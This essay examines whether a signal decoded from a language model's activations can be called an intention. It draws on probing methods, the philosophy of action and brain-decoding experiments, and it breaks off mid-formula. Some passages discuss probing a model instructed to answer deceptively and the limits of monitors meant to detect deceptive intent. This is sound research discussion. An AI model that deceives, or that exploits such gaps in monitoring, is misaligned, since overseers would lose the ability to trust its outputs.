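# When can a decodable internal signal be called an AI system's intention?

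## What is being claimed when a decoded signal is called an intention?

To intend something is to have settled on doing it. Someone who intends to take the train to Vienna tomorrow has stopped comparing trains with flights and started fitting the rest of the day around the train. Researchers can often predict what an artificial neural network will write, or which move it will make in a game, from its internal activity alone. Some call the predictive signal the network's intention, plan or belief. Others think this description goes further than the evidence. Neuroscientists have long had a similar argument about experiments that predict people's choices from brain recordings.

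### Tokens and activations

Many of the recent experiments concern language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might put the highest probability on "be" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The software then picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw that favours probable ones), adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of three paragraphs takes several hundred such rounds. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they produce that text in the same way. No programmer has built in a step at which the network drafts its next sentence and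 stores it. If something like a plan for the sentence exists, training has produced it, and researchers have to look for it.

Inferring that a device cannot intend anything because it was built to predict tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They argue that the training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the trained network does. Chatbots also undergo further training on example conversations and on human rankings of answers.

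Researchers look for the signal in the network's activations. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" picks up information from "class" as it passes through the layers. The activations at a given layer and position are the numbers in the list at that point. Researchers can record every one of them exactly, which no scanner can do for activity in a brain.

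### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since they take readings without changing it. The idea has a precedent in brain imaging, where neuroscientists train the same sort of classifier on scans to find out what information the brain represents at a given time (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

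Take an invented case. A researcher has a thousand questions of the form "Should I go to Vienna by train or by plane?" and wants to know whether the model's recommendation is already readable when the model has finished the question and written nothing. She records the activations at the last token of each question, lets the model answer, and labels each recording 1 if the answer was "train" and 0 if it was "plane". The probe is the formula

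p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of "train". Training consists of adjusting w and b until p comes close to the labels on, say, 600 of the questions. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that played no part in the training. Without this held-out test the result would mean little, because a probe with thousands of weights can simply memorise a few hundred labels.

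Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1.2, 0.4), with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The probe's estimate is therefore about an 82% chance that the model will recommend the train.

Real probes can do better than that. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one that reads the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B and tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set.

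Alain and Bengio describe such a probe as testing only whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor. They also point out that a network never adds information about its input as it passes the input forward. If the software always picks the most probable token, the Vienna question and the network's fixed weights already determine the answer, so information about the answer is in a sense present in the raw question. The probe's success also shows that a weighted sum is enough to extract that information at this layer.

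Researchers keep their probes simple because a powerful enough probe can extract almost any concept from a network, even if the network has no knowledge of it. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German and looks into the brain of someone who does not. The mind-reader could use the brain's responses to letter combinations to piece together a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, but all the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's.

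### Removing, replacing and adding

A probe changes nothing in the network, so it cannot show what a signal does. To find out, researchers intervene by altering activations while the network is running, letting the remaining layers finish, and comparing the output with that of an undisturbed run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the indirect effect of the part whose activations were altered.

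One intervention is removal, in which the researcher subtracts from h its component along w. In the Vienna case, this turns (1.2, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.8). The product w·h is then zero, as it is for every other question treated this way, so the probe's reading is always 0.38.

Replacement means overwriting the activations with ones recorded on another input, such as a question where the model recommended the plane. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the standard version, activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. If the second run then produces the first run's output, the layer the activations came from matters to that output.

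The researcher can also add a signal, which is called steering. Adding half of w to the original activations gives (2.2, −0.1) and raises the probe's reading to 0.98.

Arithmetic guarantees these shifts in the probe's reading. The experiment tests whether the model's recommendation shifts too. Even then, the result can depend on the choice of substitute. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers will identify different components as important depending on whether they substitute zeros, values from other inputs or random noise.

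### One word, several uses

AI researchers used the word "intention" long before anyone probed a language model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the term contested and lists several meanings researchers have given it, including a persistent goal and an instrumental goal (one that serves some further goal). In the tradition of "belief-desire-intention" agents, the designer decides what counts as an intention, so nobody needs to decode it, but a trained network's internal states come unlabeled.

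The broadest use of "intention" is in Vera's *Intention Collapse* (2026). Vera's "intention state" is the whole set of activations, across a chosen group of layers, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model selects its first token. "Collapse" is the step from this rich state to a single string of words. Vera trains a probe on the state to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct. The main study covers three models and three question sets, with 200 questions for each pairing of model and set. Vera trains the probe on 60% of the questions, chooses its settings on 20% and tests it on the remaining 20%. As a check, Vera retrains the probes on shuffled labels, and these do no better than chance.

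The properly trained probes beat chance in only some of the settings. A smaller experiment with Mistral-7B shows how easily raw accuracy can mislead. When asked to give only the answers to school maths problems, the model got 94.5% of them wrong. The probe predicted success or failure with 93.5% accuracy, slightly worse than always predicting failure. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, where guessing scores 0.5, the probe scored 0.56, with a margin of error that included 0.5. When the prompt told the model to work step by step, the score rose to 0.65, which is modest but hard to explain by chance.

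Even if the signal exists, correctness is an odd thing to look for in an intention. A pupil who is about to get a sum wrong does not intend to, so a teacher who foresees the mistake has not read an intention. Also, every prompt leaves the network in some state before the first token, so every prompt produces an intention under Vera's definition, including the control prompts that ask for aimless musings about numbers. The definition therefore cannot distinguish the cases in which the network has settled on something from those in which it has not.

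Vera is careful in other respects. The paper describes the link between its measures and accuracy as correlational, and Vera declines to say that language models have intentions "in the conscious or phenomenological sense". But that disclaimer is about consciousness. It doesn't address whether anything in the state functions as an intention does in a person, which is the question that experiments have some hope of answering.

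Other researchers are more cautious. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports probes that predict a coming rhyme word from activations at the preceding line break, and uses the term "planning-compatible representations", which doesn't imply that the model has a plan. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the practice of mapping internal signals onto beliefs, desires and intentions, arguing that the methods are too fragile.

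### Five claims

Much of the confusion comes from the fact that one probe result can seem to support several different statements. Suppose the Vienna probe does well on held-out questions. A researcher might report any of these:

1. Information about the coming recommendation is present in the activations.
2. The network represents the recommendation.
3. The network uses that representation in producing its answer.
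4. The representation works as an intention to recommend the train.
5. The intention is the system's own.

The probe result is direct evidence only about whether the information is present, not about the other claims in the list. Even that evidence requires held-out data, a comparison with the best trivial baseline, and a probe too simple to compute the answer itself.

Machine-learning researchers, as Millière and Buckner note, often call any activation pattern that correlates with something a representation. Philosophers usually also require that the system use the information and that the state be capable of being wrong. The standard example is a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state merely meant "whatever causes this", it could never be wrong. To say that the frog has misrepresented a bee as a fly, we need an account of what the state is for,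 which usually appeals to evolution or, for a network, to training.

An experiment by Alain and Bengio shows why the extra conditions are worth having. They attached probes to a digit-recognition network whose weights were still random, and the random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The probes could read information about the digits, but the network had not been trained to use it.

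A network may also use a representation for something other than what the researcher has in mind. For example, it might use a representation of trains to choose the right vocabulary, while its recommendation depends on something else. Showing that the representation helps produce the recommendation therefore requires interventions with controls.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that the features a probe reads can differ greatly from those the model uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a truth probe on its activations. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked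 high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily disturbed the probe's reading the most but flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features.

Suppose the Vienna signal also passes that test, so removing it changes the recommendation. It could still be a belief that the user dislikes flying, or a forecast that a text of this kind will go on to mention trains, rather than an intention. Both could be decoded in advance and would affect the answer. Chalmers (2025) argues more generally in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the active concepts is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" are both active in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the whole proposition and whether the system believes it, wants it or merely supposes it.

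*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts Cohen and Levesque's definition, in which "choice with commitment" sets intention apart. Evidence of such a choice would have to show that the state excludes the plane and holds steady while the model works out the rest of its answer.

A decoded intention may belong to a character the model is writing rather than to the system itself. When a language model writes a story in which a detective decides to leave Vienna on the night train, its activations may well encode that decision, and the encoding may shape the next paragraph. Few people would say that the network intends to leave Vienna. The polite assistant that recommends trains is arguably also a character in a text. To attribute the intention to the system, a researcher would need to know whether the state is specific to one character or plays the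 same role when the model writes as another.

### What hangs on the word

Someone who says "the model intends to recommend the train" claims more than someone who says "a probe predicts that the model will recommend the train". The first statement suggests that the model will stick to the recommendation under mild pressure and make the rest of its advice consistent with it. If the only evidence is a probe score, that statement misleads listeners about what to expect. Intentions also matter to theories of how words get their meaning. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers disagree about whether language models can form such intentions, and about whether their words need them to refer.

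Intention also affects blame. People judge a deliberate harm differently from an accident with the same result, and *Towards Responsible AI* notes that intention is closely tied to moral responsibility. A decoded signal labelled "intention to deceive" could be used as evidence in a dispute over what an AI system did and who is responsible for it.

The practical stakes are higher in AI safety. Chalmers hopes that looking inside AI systems might reveal their goals and plans, and stresses that believing a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal. A monitor that detects only the topic will not distinguish the two. It will flag a model that is summarising a spy novel, and people who trust it to detect intentions may take the lack of a flag as proof that there are none.

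## What makes a state an intention rather than a belief, a wish or a prediction?

A device that decoded only the content of a thought could not distinguish an intention from a belief, a wish or a prediction. Suppose four people each think, "I will be on the night train to Vienna." The first is a prisoner who believes it because the police have told him they are putting him on the train. The second has no money for a ticket but wishes it were true. The third has not decided anything, but she predicts she will be on the train because she always gives in when her sister in Vienna begs her to visit. The fourth has decided to go, and he is the only one who intends to be on the train.

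### The shopper and the detective

Much of the modern debate about the difference goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In its best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both say "coffee" but the basket contains tea, the detective has made a mistake in his list and corrects the word, while the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and goes back for coffee. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A belief is supposed to match the world, while an intention is supposed to get the world to match it. To learn which kind of state a decoded "train" belongs to, a researcher has to see whether the signal or the world gets changed when the two disagree.

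Anscombe thought the difference between intending and predicting was too unclear to build a theory on. She counted orders, estimates and expressions of intention all as predictions in a broad sense, and looked for the difference in how a speaker would justify them. Someone who says "I'm going to miss the train" will mention the traffic if asked why, which is evidence that he will miss it. Someone who says "I'm going to take the train" may answer that the view is better, which is a reason to take the train, not evidence that he will. On Anscombe's account, a statement about one's own future expresses an intention when the question "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply to a person who replies "I didn't know I was doing that". People who act intentionally can normally say what they are doing without looking.

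One of Anscombe's cases shows that a person can foresee a result without intending it. A man is pumping water into a house's supply, knowing that it will poison the people inside. If he is pumping in order to poison them, he poisons them intentionally. If he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job, he has given no reason for poisoning anyone. (Anscombe goes on to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so.) In both versions, the man expects the same outcome and makes the same movements, so a signal that predicted the poisoning could come from either.

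Anscombe would also have been wary of the search for an inner signal. She argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning any extra feature that it has at the time, and she thought introspection useless for explaining what intention is. But she accepted that a man can form an intention and never act on it, so that it remains "a purely interior thing" (quoted by Schwenkler in *Intention as Belief*).

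### Reasons as causes

In a 1963 paper, the first in the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), Donald Davidson argued that a person's reasons cause the actions they explain. Many philosophers at the time held that reasons explain actions without causing them. A cook who wants a tastier stew and believes that sage will improve it has a reason to add sage. But she could have that reason and still add the sage only because she mistook it for parsley, or because someone jogged her arm. She adds it intentionally only if she does so because of her reasons, and Davidson takes this "because" to be causal.

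A desire and a belief can cause the action they would justify without making it intentional. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. Having this desire and this belief so unnerves him that his hands loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. In another, which Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, the deviation occurs outside the body. A man shoots at his victim and misses badly, but the noise sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which kill the victim.

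Davidson could say only that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that no general criterion is needed, but an experimenter still has to tell the cases apart. Suppose a climber's wish to be rid of his partner unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. If a researcher could delete the wish, the climber would hold on, and the researcher would correctly conclude that the wish helped cause the fall. But the result would be the same for a climber who dropped his partner on purpose. So if removing a signal from a network changes its answer, the signal helped cause the answer but may not be an intention. A better test would check whether the behaviour adjusts to obstacles. If the rope snagged on his glove, only a climber who meant to let go would try again.

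Davidson also changed his mind about whether an intention is a state at all. In 1963 he thought that the phrase "the intention with which he did it" did not refer to a state and was only a way of talking about an action together with the beliefs and desires behind it. He gave this up in "Intending" (1978) because of what he called pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start. Since there is no action to redescribe, the intention has to be a state of the person. Davidson then found something like it in ordinary actions. A person writing the word "action" already intends to write the "c" while still forming the "a". Researchers are looking for something similar when they try to decode a later word from a model's activations at an earlier one.

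### Bratman on plans

The most influential account of what an intention does is the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of plans. *Agents and Philosophy* summarises plans in this theory as partial, because they leave many steps open, and hierarchical, because large goals break down into smaller ones. Plans also constrain what the person later considers.

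The point of forming an intention is to settle which desire to act on. The traveller who has settled on the night train may still like the idea of flying, but something would have gone wrong if he intended to do both. Intentions in this sense control conduct. They also resist reconsideration. The traveller does not reopen the question whenever he sees an advertisement for cheap flights, though he would if the train drivers went on strike. A person who intends an end must also find some means to it, so the traveller, who has not bought a ticket, now has to work out how to get one. His intention also rules out options that conflict with it. When a friend suggests dinner in town that evening, he declines without weighing dinner against the trip again.

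An experimenter can look for each of these effects. Changing a person's intention to go to Vienna should also change what they do about the ticket, the dinner and much of the rest of the evening, whereas changing a mere wish to go may leave the dinner still an option.

### Five marks of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams draws five marks of intention from this literature in the paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", whose abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, reports a mixed verdict on language models. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, Williams explains the marks through everyday cases:

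1. Directive function. An intention has the job of changing the world. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding none, whereas a person who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and get some.
2. Reach into the future, which Williams calls distality. People form intentions about the next second and about the distant future, such as an intention to retire in one's sixties.
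3. Abstraction. An intention can leave most of the details open. Someone who intends to get a well-paid job need not have decided which job, or when, or how to go about it.
4. Commitment. Someone who wants chocolate cake and also wants to lose weight is pulled both ways. Once she intends to eat the cake she has chosen, and she will not go back over the choice without a reason.
5. Planning. An intention feeds into later decisions. Someone who intends to go away next summer has to pick a destination and buy tickets, and has to avoid other plans that would keep her at home.

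Williams presents these as a cluster of typical features rather than a definition. A state might have some and lack others, and Williams thinks it may be more informative to say which it has than to insist on a yes or no answer about whether it is an intention. The features also depend on one another. Abstract intentions need planning to fill in the details, and planning needs commitment because nobody can work out the means to an end that keeps changing.

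Directive function separates an intention from a belief, and commitment separates it from a wish. Distality and abstraction matter less here, because they describe the range of intentions a person can have. A single intention, such as the intention to snap one's fingers right now, can be neither distant nor abstract. A decoded state that concerns only the next few words could therefore still be an intention, although a system that had only such intentions would differ from people. Philosophers often distinguish intentions for the future, which organise a plan, from intentions for the present, which guide the movement itself. Brozzo (2021) disputes this distinction in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*, arguing in part that intentions for the future can do both jobs.

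### Does intending involve predicting?

Cognitivists about intention hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. The main argument is that people must have some idea of what they are doing to do it intentionally. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* borrows Kieran Setiya's example of a man who hums Beethoven's Ninth with no idea that it is driving his wife crazy. He is not driving her crazy intentionally. Similarly, a person who opens a door without knowing a cat is behind it does not intend to let the cat out.

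Strong cognitivists hold that an intention to do something is a belief that one will do it. Schwenkler, who developed the position with Berislav Marušić, points out that "I'm going to be at the conference" normally expresses both the intention and the belief, and that a person arrives at both by weighing the pros and cons of going. The view also fits how people plan, since nobody would book a hotel in a city without believing that she was going to be there.

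Cognitivists distinguish an intention from a prediction about oneself by what the belief involved is based on. Clark gives the example of a boxer, Maggie, who has never lasted three full rounds against her opponent and concludes from that record that she will go down in the third. In another version of the story, a gambler offers her money to go down in the third, and she decides to do it. In both versions she believes "I will go down in the third round". When she bases the belief on her record, she is trying to find out what will happen, and Clark calls the belief receptive. When she accepts the bribe, she bases the belief on the advantages of losing and settles what will happen by forming it. Clark calls this kind of belief directive.

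A person can believe that they will do something because they know they want to, and still not intend to do it. Clark describes an employee who longs to scold a badly behaved boss but is too sensible to intend to. The employee knows that his self-control will eventually fail, so he infers from his desire that he will scold the boss. He is probably right, and the desire will be the cause, but for now he predicts the scolding without intending it.

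So cognitivism preserves the distinction, but bases it on the state's grounds rather than its content, and a probe decodes content. To apply the test to the Vienna question, a researcher would have to find out whether the decoded state responds to reasons for recommending the train or to signs that the text is about to recommend it. The two usually occur together. A user's fear of flying, for example, is a reason to recommend the train and also good evidence that a sensible adviser will do so. The researcher would therefore need cases where one is present without the other.

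Clark accepts that intending requires a directive belief but denies that the belief is the intention or part of it. Suppose you intend to sleep in the parlour and think you will, but end up in the attic. Your thought was false, while your intention went unfulfilled, as a preference might. Schwenkler replies that we avoid calling intentions false because calling something false suggests that someone has evidence against it, and intentions were never based on evidence. We do say that the person was mistaken in thinking she would do it. The reply explains the way we talk, but it leaves open whether the mistake lay in the intention or in a belief that came with it.

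Davidson rejected even the weaker claim that intending requires belief. Someone pressing hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies may have no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he goes into "automatic pilot" on his bike, so he has no opinion about whether he will stop.

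Schwenkler answers such cases by saying that the belief has unspoken conditions, so that a speaker who has accepted an invitation believes she will give her talk if the airlines are running and her child is well. Davidson had already considered a version of this answer. Nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and a speaker who says "I'll do it if nothing prevents me" reveals almost nothing about what she expects. Clark says instead that the cyclist has a directive belief that he will stop but no receptive one, and might express it by saying "That's the plan". The dispute is now partly about how broadly to use the word "belief". On anyone's view, the boxer who goes by her record expects a result without intending it, and the cyclist intends to stop without being confident that he will. A high estimated probability is therefore a poor measure of intention.

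### When a state represents what it brings about

Everyone in this debate assumes that an intention represents what the person is to do. But many internal states produce behaviour without representing anything. A motoneuron in the spinal cord, for example, makes a muscle contract without representing a command to contract. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers and asks what distinguishes them from states that represent an outcome and help to bring it about. The challenge in the title comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked anyone calling a state a representation to explain how the job it does in the system makes it one.

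For Ward, a state is an intention only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviour when conditions differ. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. Her intention explains why she would get the ingredient in all these circumstances. The motoneuron has only one way of making the muscle contract, so a plain causal explanation is enough.

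Whether a state qualifies depends on what it could do, even if it has never done it. A brain state that has always produced the same grasping movement still qualifies if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger. Ward adds that the state's contribution must be specific, meaning that small changes in the state should make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they do the same for almost everything else she does.

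If adding the Vienna signal to a model's activations only makes the token "train" more probable, the signal is a trigger by Ward's standard. But suppose it also leads the model to recommend rail when the user has banned the word "train", when the conversation is in German, and when the answer must be a timetable. The signal would then produce the same outcome in several ways, and describing it as representing that outcome would help explain the model's behaviour.

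A critic can object that almost any state has several routes if we divide behaviour finely enough. A heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation decide how finely to divide behaviour, though whether a state is a representation would then depend on who is explaining what. Another suggestion is to distinguish two behaviours only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different, but Ward admits that this may just move the problem. The problem is real for language models, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "train" and "Train", and it would be absurd to conclude that a signal represents something because it can produce both.

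Other theorists seem to hold the opposite of Ward's view, since in their models of signalling a signal counts as a command when the receiver always responds to it in the same way. Ward replies that they assume the signal has content and ask only what kind, whereas the question here is whether it has any. A consistent response isn't enough to give a signal content, because then the heart would be commanding the blood to carry oxygen.

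Ward's standard excludes many states that neuroscientists call representations, but it is still far easier to meet than the standard for intention. A bee's dance meets Ward's standard because it gets other bees to one particular place regardless of the wind.

### What a state does and what it is for

Ward's account is causal, in that it depends on what a state does or would do. Proponents of teleosemantics would ask instead whether the state has the function of bringing about the outcome, and they usually trace functions to a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, and the noise is a by-product. This is also why a heart is defective if it cannot pump but not if it beats silently.

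In a neural network, the nearest thing to natural selection is training, which adjusts the weights to improve the network's score. A researcher who intervenes on a signal can learn what it causes now, but not whether training shaped it because of that effect. For example, strengthening a signal that tracks how formal the user's message is might make the model recommend trains, perhaps because formal travel writing mentions them more often. The signal would influence the recommendation, but that wouldn't make recommending trains its function. To show that it had that function, the researcher would need evidence from training, for instance that the signal developed because the recommendations it produced earned better scores.

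On a purely causal account, it is hard to say what a state was aiming at if it could never have succeeded, and people do intend things they cannot achieve. A selection account handles failure well but has trouble with novelty. A model may receive an instruction unlike anything in its training, and the state that guides its answer then has no selection history of its own. Defenders of selected functions can reply that training selected a general ability to follow instructions and that the new state gets its function from that ability.

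### Whether intentions have to be conscious

Neither approach to function mentions experience, nor does Bratman's account of planning. In the podcast, the interviewer Sam Bennett distinguishes how intending to drink coffee may feel, such as an urge towards the mug, from the intention's causal role, which is to make reaching for the mug more likely and to suppress competing actions. Williams's marks concern this causal role. Davidson says that someone can intend to do something without consciously deliberating, and that an intention may form so gradually that the person cannot say when it happened. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, who look to patterns in behaviour, do not require experience either.

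Anscombe and the cognitivists require a kind of awareness, since they hold that people who act intentionally know, or at least believe, that they are doing so. This awareness involves felt experience only if knowledge and belief depend on it. The philosopher John Searle tied both to consciousness by arguing that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. If Searle is right, evidence about what a signal does could not show that it was an intention unless the system was also capable of consciousness.

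## What did neuroscience learn from decoding choices in the brain?

In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet brought the question of whether an intention has to be conscious into the laboratory. He compared when people felt they had decided to move with when their brain activity began to change. Later researchers used brain scanners and classifiers to predict which of two actions a person would choose. They had an advantage over anyone studying an artificial network, because they could ask participants what they had decided and nobody doubted that the participants had intentions. They still disagreed about whether the decoded signals were intentions.

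### Libet's clock

Libet asked people to watch a fast-moving clock, move a wrist whenever they felt like it, and then report what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016), the potential began about 550 milliseconds before an unplanned movement, and people became aware of their intention about 350 milliseconds later, only some 200 milliseconds before the wrist moved. Many readers concluded that an unconscious process had already made the decision. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement during most of those 200 milliseconds.

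Both of his measurements proved unreliable. Lavazza describes an experiment by Banks and Isham, who played a tone up to 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the tone, the later people said they had formed the intention to press, so they must have partly inferred the time of the intention from what happened afterwards.

Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, collect evidence that much of the readiness potential reflects a general expectation that something is about to happen. In one experiment, the readiness potential started at least 600 milliseconds before participants could know when to move or which hand to use. A similar potential also appears before people decide not to move, so it is poor evidence of an intention to move.

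Haggard and Eimer measured a more specific signal. They let people choose which hand to move and recorded how much more active the motor cortex was on the side of the brain that controls the chosen hand. This difference appeared about 800 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported having made their choice about 450 milliseconds after that. But when Guggisberg's group measured faster brain rhythms in seven people, the difference appeared 194 milliseconds before the movement, while people reported having the intention 255 milliseconds before it. These two times did not differ significantly. Whether awareness lags behind the decision therefore depends on which signal a researcher treats as the start of the decision.

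### Plans to add or subtract

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), Haynes, Sakai and colleagues studied intentions that people already knew they had. Participants lay in a scanner and secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. They kept the choice in mind for a delay of varying length before doing the calculation and revealing which task they had chosen. The researchers trained a classifier on one small patch of the brain at a time to see where the two plans produced different patterns of activity.

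Bownds (2007) reproduces the resulting map in *Brain imaging can infer your hidden intentions*. During the delay, the classifier could tell the plans apart significantly better than chance from regions near the midline of the brain. The map marks another set of regions for the period when people carried out the task.

Neuroscientists already knew that the front of the brain becomes more active when people pursue a goal, but this activity might have reflected general preparation or keeping both options in mind. A pattern that differs between adding and subtracting is more specific, but it could still come from silently repeating the word "add" or picturing a plus sign, which a person can do without intending to add. Haynes and colleagues knew that an intention was present because they had asked people to form one and people then acted on it. The classifier located information in the brain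 that correlated with the intention. Without the instructions and the later behaviour, the same pattern would have been much weaker evidence that anyone intended to add.

### Left or right, seconds ahead

In the most famous of these experiments, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) studied choices that people had not yet consciously made. They asked participants to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed every half second, and after each press the participants picked out the letter they had seen when they made up their minds. Participants reported making almost 89% of these decisions within the last second before the press.

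The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. They trained a separate classifier for each place in the brain and each moment before and after the press. After people had decided, classifiers could decode the choice from motor areas, as expected. But classifiers could already predict the choice seven seconds before the reported decision from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. A region further back, near the midline, was also predictive before the decision. Blood oxygen changes a few seconds after neural activity, so the relevant activity may have preceded the reported decision by as much as ten seconds.

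The frontopolar cortex did not become more active overall in this period. Only its fine pattern of activity differed between left and right choices. Classifiers could not use this pattern to predict early on when the person would press. They could predict the timing up to five seconds ahead from other areas, mainly ones involved in preparing movements. So at that stage no single region held information about both which button the person would press and when.

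Soon and colleagues describe the accuracy of the early predictions as high, but Guggisberg and Mottaz put it at 55–60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful 7-tesla scanner. The scans had voxels 1 millimetre across instead of 3, but covered only the frontopolar region. They tested 12 people and excluded one whose choices were slow and unbalanced. The classifiers' accuracy rose above chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and reached 57% just before it. The predictive area was in the left hemisphere, whereas Soon and colleagues had found it in the right.

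Even 57% presumably overstates how well the classifier could have predicted a single press. Each five-minute run contained about 11 presses. The analysis summarised all the left presses of a run in one pattern and all the right presses in another, and the classifier's task was to tell the two apart. Pooling several presses reduces noise, which makes this task easier than predicting a single press.

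Bode and colleagues also found that the patterns became more alike from one scan to the next as the decision approached. After the decision, the region no longer contained readable information about the choice. They suggest that the activity slowly evolves towards a final pattern, and that a conscious decision follows once the pattern is stable enough.

### A decision or a bias?

Soon and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the decision was first made in the frontopolar cortex and then stored in the region further back until it reached awareness. On this reading, a person who feels that she is choosing the left button is learning of a choice her brain made several seconds before.

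The early activity might instead be a bias that influences the later decision. Suppose a slow fluctuation in the brain makes someone slightly more likely to press left at some times and right at others, so that she presses the favored side 60% of the time. A perfect measurement of this bias would predict 60% of her presses correctly, even though she had not yet decided when it was taken.

Low accuracy doesn't show which of these readings is right, because even a finished decision would be hard to decode from a blurry scan. Better instruments do improve prediction. Guggisberg and Mottaz report that Fried and colleagues, who recorded from single neurons in people's brains, could predict the choice of hand with about 70% accuracy more than a second before the reported intention. But these predictions were made much closer to the movement than the seven-second ones, so they don't show how much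 of the uncertainty in the seven-second predictions came from the scanner.

Evidence that a person has committed to a choice would be more useful. One test would be to offer someone a small reward for pressing the right button when she seems to have chosen the left. If she has already settled on the left, the reward should make her reconsider, whereas a mere leaning should just be outweighed. The two cases might differ in how long she takes to switch or how large a reward she needs. None of these experiments included such a test. In a press release distributed by the German science news service idw, Haynes said it was still unclear where the final decision is made and whether a person can reverse a decision that these areas have prepared.

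Bode and colleagues accept that their results do not show that the frontopolar activity causes the decision. They also accept that a slight, unnoticed tendency to press the buttons in a regular order might have contributed to the signal. They reply, correctly, that the choice would still have been predictable before people were aware of it, but such a tendency would also make it predictable. They found no clear regularity in the order of presses, but they admit that each run had too few presses for their test to show much.

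Guggisberg and Mottaz propose instead that the early signals belong to a conscious but unfinished weighing of options. In Libet's method, people report only the moment of the final decision, not the earlier stages. Bode and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In a questionnaire after the scan, none of their participants recalled thinking about the decisions beforehand, and several said they had thought about nothing at all. But people may not remember a faint, brief inclination ten seconds before each of a hundred button presses.

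### Schurger's threshold

If biases can come from slow fluctuations, the readiness potential may have a similar origin. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, propose that someone in Libet's experiment begins by bringing her motor system close to the point of moving. Random fluctuations then determine when she actually moves. Their model follows a level of activity x, which changes at each small time step Δt:

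new x = x + (I − kx)Δt + random noise

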